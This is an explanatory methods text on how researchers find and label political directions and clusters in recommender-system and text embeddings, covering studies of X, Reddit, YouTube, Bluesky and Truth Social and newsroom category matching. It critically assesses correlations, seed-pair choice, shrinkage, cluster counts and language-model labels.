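The first coordinate has a correlation of 0.67 with the scores, and the second has almost none (−0.09). Yet the first minus the second matches the scores perfectly. An analyst who checked only single coordinates would miss half of what the space contains about these people's politics, and might discard the second as irrelevant.

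Bouchaud and Ramaciotti ran a separate search for each trait. They had estimated age and gender from profile names, texts and photos, and interest in news from each account's last 200 posts. Popularity is the account's rank by number of followers. The squared correlation is the share of a trait's variation that the direction accounts for.

| Trait | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
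| Left-Right position | 0.887 | 79% |
| Anti-elite position | 0.863 | 74% |
| Interest in news | 0.848 | 72% |
| Popularity | 0.730 | 53% |
| Age | 0.562 | 32% |
| Gender | 0.384 | 15% |

The estimates of age and gender contain errors of their own, which lower the correlation that any direction can reach. Only the political labels come from follower links, like most of the data behind the reconstruction, and this gives them an advantage. The table therefore doesn't show that the space contains five times as much information about politics as about gender.

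The Left-Right direction does not seem to be a proxy for age or gender. Among these accounts, Left-Right positions correlated only weakly with age (0.128) and gender (−0.079). The directions themselves were also close to perpendicular, and only those for age and interest in news had a statistically significant alignment.

Perpendicular directions can still rank accounts similarly if the accounts are spread unevenly through the space. Accounts further along the Left-Right direction also tended to be further along the popularity direction, with a rank correlation of 0.404. The researchers describe the traits as largely independent, which is fair for age and gender but slightly overstated for popularity. An analyst who moved accounts along either the Left-Right or the popularity direction should expect the other to matter too.

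### How much of the match could be chance?

A search that can freely choose 256 weights will find some match even for meaningless labels. In the small example, two weights and a constant had to fit four people. With only three people, some direction would have matched almost any scores perfectly.

With 256 weights and 8,249 people, random labels would give a correlation of about √(256 / 8,248), or 0.18. The researchers checked this by shuffling the real labels among the accounts 10,000 times and repeating the search each time. Only 1% of the shuffles produced a correlation above 0.194, far below the 0.887 found with the real labels. A standard correction for the number of weights lowers the 0.887 to about 0.883.

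So chance is not a serious explanation, but a correction does not replace a direct test. The usual test finds the direction using, say, 80% of the labelled accounts and measures the correlation on the other 20%. The main text of the paper does not report this correlation for Left-Right positions. The researchers held out 10% of the data to test predicted suggestions, not political labels. Anyone repeating this work should report the held-out correlation, which takes a few minutes to compute once the embedding exists. Ideally, the held-out set would be made up of whole groups of connected accounts, because accounts that follow each other are not independent.

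The researchers instead examined accounts across the whole space, including the 69% without political labels. They listed the words, hashtags and followed accounts that were unusually common at each end of the direction. They also compared followers of MPs from three parties. Followers of La France Insoumise, on the left, came first, then followers of Renaissance, in the centre, and then followers of the Rassemblement National, on the right. The words and hashtags are the best evidence, since neither the yardstick nor the reconstruction used them. The party test adds little, because the yardstick already measures who follows which MPs.

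### How stable is the reconstruction?

A direction is only useful if another team, or the same team with slightly different data, would get much the same space. The researchers retrained the embedding under different conditions. They shifted, rotated and stretched each new version to fit the original as closely as possible, then measured the match with R², where 1 would be a perfect match.

| What changed | R² with the original |
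|---|---|
| Nothing except the randomness of training | 0.85 |
| Added 19.6% artificial suggestions, to imitate those seen on other devices | 0.84 |
| Removed 36.9% of the volunteers' follows | 0.80 |
| Only suggestions from before May 2023 | 0.78 |
| Only suggestions from after May 2023 | 0.77 |
| Only the 284 volunteers who said they were men | 0.65 |
| Only the 218 left-leaning volunteers | 0.61 |
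| Only the 186 volunteers over 35 | 0.55 |

Even identical data gives only 0.85, so that is the baseline for the other figures. The reconstruction holds up well when links are missing or the period changes, but much less well when the suggestions come from one group of volunteers.

There are two possible reasons for the drop. Different kinds of people may get suggestions that imply different spaces, which would be a problem because the volunteers were mostly left-leaning men over 35. Or the embedding may get worse when trained on fewer than half the volunteers. Retraining on random groups of about 186 would show how much of the drop comes from size alone. The smallest group also had the lowest match, which fits the second explanation, but three groups are too few to confirm it.

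Another limitation is that these tests measure how much the whole space changes, while a regulator would want to know whether accounts keep their Left-Right order. A space could change a lot in the parts that deal with sport or music while its political order stayed the same. To check the political order, an analyst would project the same accounts onto each version's Left-Right direction and compare the two orderings.

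Training length also affects R², which fell to 0.78 when the researchers made ten passes through the data. The paper is inconsistent about how many passes the reference version used, giving three in one place and eight in another. Anyone trying to reproduce the result should first check the code for the correct number.

### The same follower links on both sides

The main objection to the 0.887 is that both measures being compared use following behaviour. The yardstick places people by the MPs they follow, and the reconstruction places the same people largely by the accounts they follow and the accounts that follow them. Some of the same links may have gone into both, since the reconstruction would include MPs whom X suggested to at least two volunteers. Even with no links in common, the two measures could agree because someone who follows left-wing MPs probably also follows left-wing journalists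 and activists.

The proportions make this a serious problem. The data contained 110,164 suggestion links and 4,441,670 follow links. At the chosen mixing weight, each suggestion counted 1.67 times as much as a follow, but follow links still carried about 96% of the total weight. There were only about four suggestion links per account, which is very little evidence for setting the 256 numbers that represent an account's position.

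Even if X had chosen its suggestions without regard to politics, the follower links would still have pulled left-wing accounts together and away from right-wing ones, and the researchers would still have found a strong Left-Right direction. A high correlation is therefore not enough on its own to show that X's embedding contains such a direction.

Shared errors could also raise the correlation. For example, a reporter who covers the far right might follow forty of its politicians for work. Because of those follows, the yardstick would wrongly place her on the far right, and the reconstruction might make the same mistake. Such cases may not be rare, since the data includes so many well-known accounts.

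Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that the follower network largely determines their reconstruction, but reply that X's own recommender also learns from follower links, along with likes, shares and other signals. They argue that if a model of this design can learn people's politics from part of X's data, the full system can too. They add that traces of politics remained in the suggestions the volunteers saw, even after X had applied its later rules.

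The first part of the reply is a good argument about what such a system can learn, but 0.887 still doesn't measure what X's system had learned. The reconstruction could use all 256 numbers to tell apart 26,509 accounts, many of them involved in French politics. Twitter's embedding had to represent users all over the world, including their languages, football clubs and favourite singers. The French left-right divide may have taken up much less of it, or may have been visible only among French accounts.

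Evidence from the suggestions alone would help to answer the objection, but the main text gives very little. Training on suggestions alone gave an AUC below 0.65, as did training on follower links alone, while the best mixture reached 0.756 on the same data. So the suggestions added information that the follower links lacked. It is unclear how much of that information was political, because the main text reports no Left-Right correlation for the suggestions-only version.

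Three further tests would narrow this down:

- Compute the Left-Right correlation for the version trained only on follows. If it is also about 0.89, the suggestions contributed almost nothing to the political finding.
- Remove every link to an MP from the reconstruction and measure the correlation again. This would rule out the simplest kind of overlap, though it would leave the indirect kind.
- Compare the volunteers' places along the direction with their own answers about their politics. When they joined, volunteers could place themselves on an 11-point scale. The researchers used these answers to check their estimated traits, but they could also serve as a yardstick that owes nothing to follower links.

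The first test is the most important for claims about X. The third is better for deciding whether the direction corresponds to people's opinions at all. Removing the direction and measuring the effect on the predicted suggestions provides a separate kind of evidence.

Until someone runs tests like these, the careful conclusion is that a model built to X's published design and trained mostly on who follows whom learns a strong Left-Right direction. X's own model quite likely did too. The paper's title goes further by stating that the recommender "profiles" people, which is the claim that matters under privacy law.

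### Left and right as two separate dimensions

Faverjon and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using two kinds of behaviour. Their measure of political positions also came from follows, but they trained their recommender only on the web links that people shared. Any agreement between the two therefore cannot come from using the same follower links in both. Their model is also small enough to examine one dimension at a time. *Discovering ideological structures in representation learning spaces in recommender systems* (Faverjon and Ramaciotti, 2023) had already shown that some dimensions of such a model captured political positions. The 2026 study measured how strongly they did so and checked other explanations.

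It used a measure called the attribution factor. For each point on the political scale, the researchers took the users at that point and calculated

(their average on a latent dimension − everyone's average) ÷ standard deviation of that dimension.

They then ignored the signs and averaged the results across the whole scale. Suppose the far left scores 2.0 on some dimension, the moderate left 0.4, and the centre, moderate right and far right −0.4 each. The overall factor is (2.0 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4) ÷ 5 = 0.72. Each part of the scale counts equally, however many people are in it, so a small group at one end can produce a high factor. The factor is not a correlation, so it isn't comparable with the 0.887 from the X study.

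Two of the twelve dimensions (L0 to L11) stood out on the Left-Right scale. High values on L4, which had a factor of 0.94, indicated users on the left, and high values on L3, which had a factor of 0.59, indicated users on the right. One sentence in the paper reverses these labels, but the caption of the relevant figure and the results for news outlets both support the labels given here.

The news outlets provide the most independent check in either study. An earlier project had grouped the main French media sites by which sites linked to each other in their articles, so its categories don't depend on what Twitter users follow or share. On L3, the categories furthest above average were "Identitarian", at 1.18 standard deviations, and "Right-Wing", at 0.81. On L4, "Left-Wing" sites were 1.77 standard deviations above average, and the next highest category, local news, was 0.48 above. The dimensions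 therefore separate left-wing from right-wing outlets, as they do users.

Faverjon and colleagues did not allow negative numbers, which is probably part of the reason their model had two political dimensions when the X study found one direction. A model with negative numbers can put left-wing users and sites at −1 and right-wing ones at +1 on a single dimension. Multiplying a user's number by a site's gives +1 if they are on the same side and −1 if they are not, so one dimension is enough to match users with sites on their side. Without negative numbers, the model needs one dimension where the left scores high and another where the right does.

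The search used in the X study would also have turned those two dimensions into one direction. If a left-wing user is at (0, 1) on L3 and L4, a centrist at (0, 0) and a right-wing user at (1, 0), then L3 minus L4 gives −1, 0 and +1, which is a perfect Left-Right order. The X study therefore cannot show whether X's model represents politics as one line or as two separate groups. This matters because, with two dimensions, an engineer could weaken the one for right-wing tastes and leave the left-wing one alone, and anyone who looked only at the combined direction might not notice that the change was one-sided.

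"Left" and "right" are also slightly too simple as names for L4 and L3. Users with high values on either dimension tended to be hostile to elites, which is common on both the far left and the far right in France. The strongest dimension for the anti-elite scale was L6, with a factor of 0.44, but users with high values on L6 showed very little hostility to elites. Labelling it "anti-elite" because of the strong match would therefore reverse its meaning.

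Age and gender explained little, with highest factors of 0.16 and 0.14 across all twelve dimensions. The researchers also tested occupation, language and interests, and concluded that these mattered far less than politics for L3 and L4. That is clearly true for L4, but the case is weaker for L3, since language reached a factor of 0.45 on these dimensions and interest in ecology 0.40, not far below the 0.59 for Left-Right position. Interest in ecology is partly political. Language is a more serious alternative explanation, because people who share links in different languages will share different sites whatever their politics. Repeating the analysis with only French-language accounts would show whether L3 still separates the right from everyone else.

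## Labelling clusters from known examples

The French researchers could search for a political direction because they already had a survey-calibrated scale for thousands of users. Most analysts have no such scale. Forum users may never follow a politician, and video channels, unlike members of parliament, usually have no declared party. Analysts can instead start from a few examples whose politics are clear, such as two party forums or a list of rated newspapers, and use them to label everything else in the space.

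### Seed pairs on Reddit

Waller and Anderson (2021), in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, did this for Reddit, a site made up of thousands of forums called subreddits. They used 5.1 billion comments from 2005 to 2018 to give each of the 10,006 largest subreddits a list of 150 numbers. Training treated every comment as a link between an account and a subreddit and ignored the comment's text, so subreddits with similar commenters ended up close together. Reddit personalised little of what people saw in those years, so the positions mostly reflect where people chose to comment.

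The method starts from a seed pair, two communities that are alike except in the trait the analyst wants to measure. For party politics, Waller and Anderson chose r/democrats and r/Conservative. They then took these steps:

1. Subtract the position of r/democrats from that of r/Conservative.
2. Pair every subreddit with each of its ten nearest neighbours, which gives about 100,000 pairs of similar communities.
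3. Find the nine pairs whose differences point most nearly the same way as the seed pair's, without using any community twice.
4. Average the ten differences to get the direction.
5. Score each subreddit by the inner product of its position with that direction.

A subreddit's score is therefore its average similarity to the ten right-hand communities minus its average similarity to the ten left-hand ones.

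The two seeds need to be alike so that subtracting one from the other cancels what they share. Suppose the first of two dimensions captures how much a community discusses politics, and the second captures its political side. The left seed is at (0.8, −0.6) and the right seed is at (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting the left seed from the right gives (0, 1.2), which leaves only the difference in side. A community at (0.6, −0.8) has a dot product of −0.96 with this vector, which puts it on the left.

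If we replace the right seed with a less political community at (0, 1), the difference becomes (−0.8, 1.6). A community at (−1, 0), which has no political side, now scores 0.8 and looks right-wing only because it doesn't discuss politics.

The nine extra pairs make the direction less dependent on the quirks of two forums. Some of the pairs the algorithm found are easy to defend, such as r/askhillarysupporters with r/AskTrumpSupporters, or r/liberalgunowners with r/Firearms. Others are odd. The algorithm paired r/lastweektonight, about a television comedy show, with r/CGPGrey, about a maker of educational videos. It also put r/ShitRConservativeSays, whose name suggests it mocks conservatives, at the right-wing end of a pair. One bad pair in ten has a limited effect on the direction, but anyone who publishes such a scale should also publish the pairs.

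### How well the Reddit scores hold up

To test the scores, Waller and Anderson read 125 subreddit descriptions that contained words such as "progressive" or "republican", and classed 32 communities as left-wing and 18 as right-wing. These labels had a correlation of 0.92 with the scores. The correlation is strong, but the test was fairly easy because it left out the 75 communities whose descriptions had no clear political leaning.

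The scores of city subreddits correlated much more weakly with the Republican margin in each metropolitan area in the 2016 presidential election. The correlation was 0.39 in the main text and 0.42 in the methods section, so the scores accounted for only 15% to 18% of the variation in that margin. One likely reason is that the people who comment on a city's subreddit are a poor sample of its voters. The score distinguishes left-wing from right-wing forums well, but it is not reliable enough for a newspaper to rank cities by their politics.

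*Echo tunnels* (2023) later gave some further support. It combined the Reddit scores with ratings of news outlets and found that right-leaning communities shared a disproportionate amount of right-leaning news.

### How political is a community at all?

A community gets a left-wing score when it shares many commenters with other communities on the left, whether or not it discusses politics. r/progressive, a forum for a political movement, is 4.0 standard deviations to the left of the average subreddit. r/LesbianGamers, a forum for women who love women and enjoy video games, is 2.2 standard deviations to the left.

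To tell such cases apart, Waller and Anderson built a second measure, called "partisan-ness". It adds the two positions in each pair instead of subtracting them as the first measure does, so a community scores high if it resembles both sides. In the small example, the sum of the well-matched seeds is (1.6, 0). Communities at (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8) have the same left-wing score of −0.96, but their scores on the second measure are 0.96 and −0.96. On the real measure, r/progressive was 4.4 standard deviations above average and r/LesbianGamers was 1.2 below.

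The researchers used this measure to classify 553 subreddits as explicitly political. The cut-off included 92% of the communities that had declared a side. Without a step like this, an audit of "left-wing content" might wrongly count a gaming forum as political.

The measure can also show political differences within a cluster. Waller and Anderson sorted the subreddits into 30 clusters and labelled them by hand, using names such as "Music" and "Politics", and "General interest" for the six with no clear theme. The "Politics" cluster contained both left-wing and right-wing communities, and 77% of its communities were in the leftmost or rightmost fifth of all subreddits. A cluster's topic label can therefore be correct without indicating its political side, and an average score for the "Politics" cluster would hide the split.

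### Different seeds, different scales

Waller and Anderson repeated the procedure with r/hillaryclinton and r/The_Donald as the seed pair. The new scores correlated at only 0.55 with the old ones, although both pairs contrast Democrats with Republicans. Waller and Anderson's explanation is that r/The_Donald represents Trump's online supporters, who behaved differently from the established Republican base. When they changed the seeds for gender and age, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.90.

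The choice of seed pair also affected the measured link between age and partisanship. On the original scale, communities with younger users leaned right, with a correlation of −0.37 between the age and partisan scores. With the second seed pair, the correlation was only −0.13. A label such as "similar to r/Conservative" is clumsier than "right-wing", but it lets readers see what the analyst measured.

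Researchers who measure bias in text have the same problem with seed words. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 influential papers. They used several published lists of words for women to measure how closely book reviews associated women with unpleasant things. The results were consistent across lists for romance reviews but very different for reviews of history and biography. Two other lists, meant to contrast Black and white surnames, both included Harris and Robinson. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022) repeated the analysis and confirmed the results.

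The labels on known examples can also go out of date. *Retweeting patterns reveal partisan asymmetries in information sharing* (2026), a study of the 2020 US election, labels whitehouse.gov as left. But the Trump administration ran that site on election day in 2020 and runs it again now. Each label should therefore have a date beside it.

Even a well-chosen pair gives only one scale. Monti, Manco and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Ideological Embeddings from Information Cascades*, instead learned a separate position for each topic from what people passed on. Their model assumes that someone reshares an item when they care about its topic and agree on that topic with the person who shared it. If φ is the chance that a person takes one of the two sides, the chance that users u and v agree is

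φ(u)φ(v) + (1 − φ(u))(1 − φ(v)).

Two people who each have a 0.9 chance of taking a given side agree 82% of the time. If one has a 0.9 chance and the other a 0.1 chance, they agree 18% of the time.

On the economy, the model put r/hillaryclinton closer to r/republican than to r/sandersforpresident, the forum for supporters of Bernie Sanders. On Clinton's use of a private email server, the Sanders forum was closer to r/republican and r/The_Donald than to r/hillaryclinton. No single left-right direction can reproduce both arrangements. An analyst who expects such splits should choose a seed pair for each issue.

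### Carrying the scale to YouTube

Seed pairs are easier to find on Reddit than elsewhere, because Reddit has many pairs of forums that differ in only one respect. Boesinger, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Tube2Vec*, had much more trouble finding such pairs among YouTube channels. They instead used the Reddit scale for 44,000 channels that had over 100,000 subscribers and published mainly in English.

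The first of three embeddings placed each YouTube channel at the weighted average position of the subreddits that had linked to it. The second used the titles and descriptions of each channel's 50 most recent videos. The third used YouTube's recommendations to a visitor with no viewing history, placing channels close together if YouTube often recommended one from the other.

The Reddit direction applies to the first embedding because they share the same space. For the other two, the researchers trained a model to predict a channel's Reddit-based score from its position. They then compared all three with labels from earlier studies and with crowdworkers' judgements.

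| Test | Sharing on Reddit | Titles and descriptions | YouTube recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right order, 113 channels with existing labels | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Left-right order, 100 channels ranked by crowdworkers | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Odd channel out, 292 sets of three | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The first two rows are rank correlations. In the third test, crowdworkers saw three channels and picked the one least like the others. The figures for this test show how often each embedding's result matched the workers' choice when all five agreed. Guessing would give about 0.33.

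The sharing embedding was best at matching existing political labels and worst at judging which channels were alike. The paper helps explain this with the example of a gun-rights channel and a gun-control group. They talk about the same subject, so their titles put them close together, but the gun-control group is politically closer to a vegan channel. That connection can show up in who shares their videos, even when the videos have no words in common.

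The first row does not prove that YouTube's recommendations contain less political information than Reddit links. The political scores for the recommendation embedding came from a model trained to copy the Reddit scores, so they contain the errors in those scores plus new ones. With the crowdworkers' rankings, the gap between the two embeddings disappeared. A newsroom could start with the sharing embedding to sort channels by politics, but the recommendation embedding is the better choice for learning which channels YouTube treats as related.

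### Labelling clusters by the news they cite

In *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*, Ameen and Healey (2026) used links to news outlets to find seeds for platforms without subreddits. They collected about 1.3 million posts from the six months before the 2024 US election, roughly half from Bluesky, where most users lean left, and half from Truth Social, where most lean right.

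A language model placed each post in the space according to its text, whereas a recommender would use people's behaviour. The labelling steps would work in either kind of space, as long as some items link to outlets with known politics.

The researchers sorted the posts into 36 clusters with k-means, which assigns every post to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its posts, and repeats until nothing changes. To label the clusters, they used ratings from AllSides, a service that rates US news outlets on a five-point scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right). The ratings covered 104 of the outlets people cited, 48 on the left, 46 on the right and 10 in the centre. Each cluster's score was the average rating of the outlets its posts cited, adjusted where there was little evidence. The researchers labelled clusters scoring 0.5 or above as right-leaning and those scoring −0.5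 or below as left-leaning.

At most about 4% of the posts contributed to these labels, because the data contained only 56,408 citations of rated outlets. About 30% of the citations on Truth Social were links to Rumble, which is rated +1 but hosts videos from many people. The scale is also coarse, since Fox News and the far-right site Gateway Pundit are both rated +2.

An outlet's rating seems to be a fair guide to the politicians who link to it, since *News sharing on social media* found that the news they share is an exceptionally strong signal of their ideology. Ordinary users may be less consistent. *Curation Bubbles*, by Green, McCabe and colleagues, studied news sharing on Twitter and Facebook. According to Political Science Now's *The Science of Your Social Media Sources*, it found that partisans share stories that suit their side even from outlets they do not usually read. If outlet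 ratings were used to label clusters, a left-wing user who shared a Fox News report that embarrasses Trump would count as evidence for a right-leaning cluster.

Averaging over many links reduces the effect of such cases, unless a whole cluster consists of them. Repeating the labelling with a different set of ratings is a useful check. Media Cloud's *3 Approaches to Quantifying US Partisanship in News Sources* describes several sets of ratings based on who reads or shares each outlet.

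### Shrinkage when evidence is thin

A cluster with one link to Breitbart should not get the same label as a cluster with a thousand. Ameen and Healey dealt with this through shrinkage, which pulls a cluster's average towards the overall average when there is little evidence. The adjusted score is

B × (cluster average) + (1 − B) × μ, where B = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n).

Here μ is the prior mean (the average rating across all posts with citations), τ² is the variance of those ratings, σ² is the variance within the cluster, and n is the number of posts in the cluster that cite a rated outlet. When n is large, B is close to 1 and the estimate is close to the cluster's own average.

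Suppose μ is 0, both variances are 1 and the cluster's average is +0.9.

| Posts with citations | B | Adjusted score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Neutral |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 | Right-leaning |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.75 | Right-leaning |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.86 | Right-leaning |

With these values, a second link is enough to change the label. An analyst who considers two links too few should also set a minimum number of citations, because shrinkage does not guarantee one.

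The formula has a weakness when n is very small. If a cluster has two links and both go to Breitbart, its variance is zero, so B is 1 and the cluster keeps the full score of +2. The variance within a cluster cannot be estimated from a single link. The table avoids the problem only by using an assumed variance of 1. When a cluster has too few links to estimate its own variance from, an analyst could use a typical variance from larger clusters.

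For a cluster with no citations, the formula gives the prior mean, which is about +0.2 based on the published totals. This is inside the neutral band, but "unlabelled" would be a better name than "neutral", since nobody has any evidence about the cluster's politics.

Shrinkage made almost no difference to the eight seed clusters, which mattered most in this study, because each had at least 640 citations. A bigger risk for large clusters is that opposite views cancel out. If half the links are rated −2 and half +2, the average is 0 however many links there are. Analysts should therefore publish the spread of ratings as well as the average, so that readers can tell a divided cluster from a centrist one.

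### From seed clusters to a score for every post

Ameen and Healey then paired left-leaning clusters with right-leaning ones and took the four pairs whose centres were most similar. As on Reddit, the idea is that two similar groups with opposite labels differ mostly in their politics. They averaged the four differences between paired centres and scored every post by its inner product with that average.

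Some pairs were much better matched than others. The best, with a cosine similarity of 0.70, compared Democrats' criticism of their own party's strategy with attacks on Democrats. The second pair compared criticism of Biden over Israel with anger about immigration. The fourth, which compared criticism of Trump with conspiracy theories, had a similarity of only 0.14. A direction built from such pairs will partly measure topic. For example, a left-wing post about the border may score too far to the right because a right-leaning seed cluster was about the border.

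The researchers tested the direction on 43,919 posts that cited rated outlets but were not in the seed clusters. The posts' scores had a correlation of 0.365 with the outlets' ratings. The correlation was 0.193 on about 848,000 posts from X, which had played no part in building the direction.

Both correlations are weak, though far too large to be chance in samples of this size. The scores account for about 13% of the variation in ratings in the first test and under 4% on X. If scores and ratings both followed bell curves, then for two X posts citing outlets with different ratings, the post with the more right-wing score would cite the more right-wing outlet about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averages over thousands of posts could still be useful, but no one should label a single post or its author this way.

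The correlation of 0.365 also needs a baseline. The average rating of cited outlets was −1.34 on Bluesky and +1.25 on Truth Social. Given these averages and the spread around them, a rule that ignored the text and called every Bluesky post left-wing and every Truth Social post right-wing would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the ratings. The text-based direction does much worse, and some of its correlation could come from differences in how people write on the two platforms. Computing the correlation separately for each platform would test this, but the paper does not report those figures. The X result avoids this problem because all its posts come from one platform, so it is better evidence that the direction captures politics, even though its correlation is lower.

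Ameen and Healey also tested whether any two clusters would have done as well, by building a direction from each of the 630 possible pairs and repeating both tests. Their own direction did better than all 630 on Bluesky and Truth Social. On X it was at the 99.5th percentile, with about three pairs matching or beating it. This is good evidence that the labels helped.

The comparison slightly favours the average of four pairs, though, because the single pairs it is compared with are noisier. Comparing it with averages of four random, oppositely labelled pairs would be a fairer test of whether choosing similar clusters helped. That test should also ignore the sign of each correlation, since a direction with a correlation of −0.4 is as useful as one with +0.4 once reversed.

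The researchers also cite changes over time as evidence that the scores capture more than the platform. Bluesky posts that mentioned Biden scored near zero or slightly right in the summer of 2024 and furthest right in September, after his withdrawal. They interpret this as falling support for Biden, which may be correct. But a chart with "right-leaning" on its axis could easily give readers the false impression that left-wing users who attack Biden have become right-wing.

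### Choosing the number of clusters

Having too few clusters puts opposing posts about the same subject together, so their ratings cancel out, while having too many leaves each cluster with few citations. Ameen and Healey chose 36 clusters using the elbow rule. They plotted the total squared distance between posts and their cluster centres against the number of clusters. This distance always falls as the number rises, so they chose the point where the curve bends and adding more clusters reduces the distance by less.

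Schubert (2022) argues in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that researchers should abandon this rule. The curve looks much the same for data with no clusters, and the position of the bend can depend on how the analyst scales the graph. Schubert tested Kneedle, the bend-finding method Ameen and Healey used, on artificial data with 25 clusters. It returned 8 when the search went up to 50 clusters and 10 when it went up to 100. It also found 4 or 5 clusters in points scattered uniformly at random. Ameen and Healey searched up to 500, so a different limit might have changed their answer.

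Schubert recommends older measures, including the variance ratio criterion, which found all 25 clusters in both searches. If E(k) is the total squared distance with k clusters and N is the number of posts, the criterion is

[(E(1) − E(k)) ÷ (k − 1)] ÷ [E(k) ÷ (N − k)].

Suppose there are 100 posts and the total distance is 1,000 with one cluster, 200 with three and 180 with four. The criterion is 194 for three clusters and 146 for four, so it selects three even though a fourth would reduce the distance further. The result still needs checking, because the criterion will also select some number of clusters for random points, although the low score will indicate the problem.

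There may be no single correct number of clusters. In Schubert's artificial data, 8 clusters captured the broad structure and 25 captured the fine detail, and either could be useful. An analyst can test political labels by repeating the whole procedure with, say, 20, 50 and 100 clusters and checking whether the same posts are still labelled left and right. If they aren't, the analyst should not publish the labels.

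### Labels written by language models

A score of +0.78 indicates which side a cluster is on, but not what its posts are about. To identify the subject, Ameen and Healey gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, five random samples of up to 300 posts from each seed cluster and asked for a short label and summary. The answers were consistent across the samples, and the researchers checked them by hand.

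Consistency is a useful minimum, but a model can give the same wrong label five times. The simplest further test is to ask people whether a label fits individual posts. *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026) did this with 500 posts from X and 500 from Bluesky, and on Bluesky people accepted about 90% of the themes a language model had assigned. The method also flags a cluster as incoherent if its most representative posts do not support its summary. However, a label as vague as "US politics" would pass such a test because it fits nearly every post in Ameen and Healey's data.

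A harder test is to make people choose between labels. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025), annotators had to pick the label that belonged to each cluster, once from labels written by a model and once from lists of twelve characteristic terms. With the model's labels, two annotators made the same choice for 38 of 50 clusters of botany papers. When annotators disagree, the label may not distinguish its cluster from the others, though they can also agree on the wrong label.

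In *ProxAnn* (2025), annotators read a sample of documents and keywords from a cluster, name the category themselves without seeing a ready-made label, and then judge how well further documents fit that category. An analyst can compare their names with the model's. The paper also adapts the instructions so that a language model can replace the annotators, which makes it affordable to test many clusters.

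Political labels need extra care because the model may be politically biased. Li and Chen, in *Who Talks to Whom*, asked language models to judge the political leaning of whole communities on Bluesky, Mastodon and Truth Social. Anyone using this method should first remove platform names and slang from the posts, since a model that recognises Truth Social could guess "right-wing" from that alone.

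A label's wording can be slanted even when its subject is correct. In Ameen and Healey's study, the labels for all four left-leaning seed clusters contain "critique" or "criticism", while those for the right-leaning clusters contain "hate", "outrage" (twice) and "extremism". The posts may deserve these words, but agreement between five samples from the same model is not enough to show whether they do. A newsroom or regulator using such labels could show unlabelled posts from each cluster to both left-wing and right-wing readers, and keep only the wording that both groups accept.

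## Matching recommendations to newsroom categories

A newsroom that runs its own recommender can examine the model directly, and it already has labels for its articles because editors sort them into sections every day. But readers do not read by section, so the clusters a recommender learns from their behaviour often don't match the editors' categories.

### The categories editors use

The simplest category is subject. The Danish tabloid Ekstra Bladet released a research dataset in which each article has one of eight labels. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues, 2026) gives the shares as entertainment 23%, news 22%, crime 18%, sports 15%, miscellaneous 9%, lifestyle 7%, erotic 3% and opinion 3%. Opinion is a genre rather than a subject, so a column about a murder trial could be crime or opinion, but it gets only one label.

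Staff at public-service organisations use many more categories. *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (Vrijenhoek, 2026) reports interviews with twelve people at a Dutch broadcaster, a news organisation and a library, who also picked a diverse set of five items from fifteen. All twelve mentioned topic, eleven mentioned category or genre, and ten mentioned the place an item was about. The news organisation, for example, wanted to cover rural areas as well as cities. Ten also mentioned viewpoint. Many distinguished between the people who make an item and the people who appear in it, which matters when deciding whose voices readers hear.

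Public value is harder to record because it is a judgement about what matters to society. *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* (Meese and Herbertson, 2025) describes two approaches. At Swedish Radio, journalists mark whether their own stories serve the broadcaster's public-service goals. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO asks thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched, and uses the answers as a weight in its recommender. NPO's scores come only from people who chose to watch, so they may differ from the scores the wider public would give.

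### Why reading behaviour cuts across them

Because a recommender places articles by who reads or shares them, it can split a single subject between clusters. Paudel and Bernstein (2021) found an example in tweets about the 2016 Brexit referendum, described in *Random Walks with Erasure*. The Daily Telegraph supported leaving the EU, but Remain supporters widely shared its report that Nigel Farage had called the Leave campaign's £350 million health-service pledge a mistake. Other Telegraph pieces were popular with Leave supporters. BBC stories about the referendum were also divided between Remain and Leave supporters. A model trained on these shares would probably separate articles that an editor would file under the same subject.

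Clusters based on readers' behaviour can also group articles by town, football club or reader age. These clusters aren't wrong, but labels such as "politics" or "sport" would describe them poorly.

### Joining tags and clusters

A newsroom can compare the two systems by tagging a set of articles, counting how many articles with each tag fall in each cluster, and naming the clusters that clearly match a tag. For example, a newsroom with 1,000 articles might decide in advance to name a cluster only if at least 75% of the articles in it share a tag.

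| Cluster | Politics | Sport | Culture | Total | Largest share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 235 | 5 | 250 | 94% | "Sport" |
| 2 | 240 | 15 | 45 | 300 | 80% | "Politics" |
| 3 | 90 | 40 | 120 | 250 | 48% | Flagged |
| 4 | 60 | 10 | 130 | 200 | 65% | Flagged |
| All | 400 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | | |

The next step is to try other kinds of tag on the flagged clusters. If 210 of the 250 articles in cluster 3 (84%) are about the north of the country, compared with 28% of all articles, "northern news" is a good name. The comparison is essential because a tag that covers 80% of the site will pass the threshold in most clusters without explaining any of them. If no tag fits cluster 4, editors should read a sample of its articles. If most concern a dispute over museum funding, for example, which belongs to both politics and culture, editors could name the cluster after the dispute,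 with a date, or leave it unnamed.

Reading down the table's columns also shows which articles a cluster misses. The name "Politics" fits Cluster 2, but the cluster contains only 240 of the 400 political articles. An editor who used it to measure or limit political coverage would miss the other 160.

When there are many tags, some will match a small cluster by chance, so the newsroom should check the cluster names on articles that weren't used to choose them. It should also repeat the comparison whenever engineers retrain the model.

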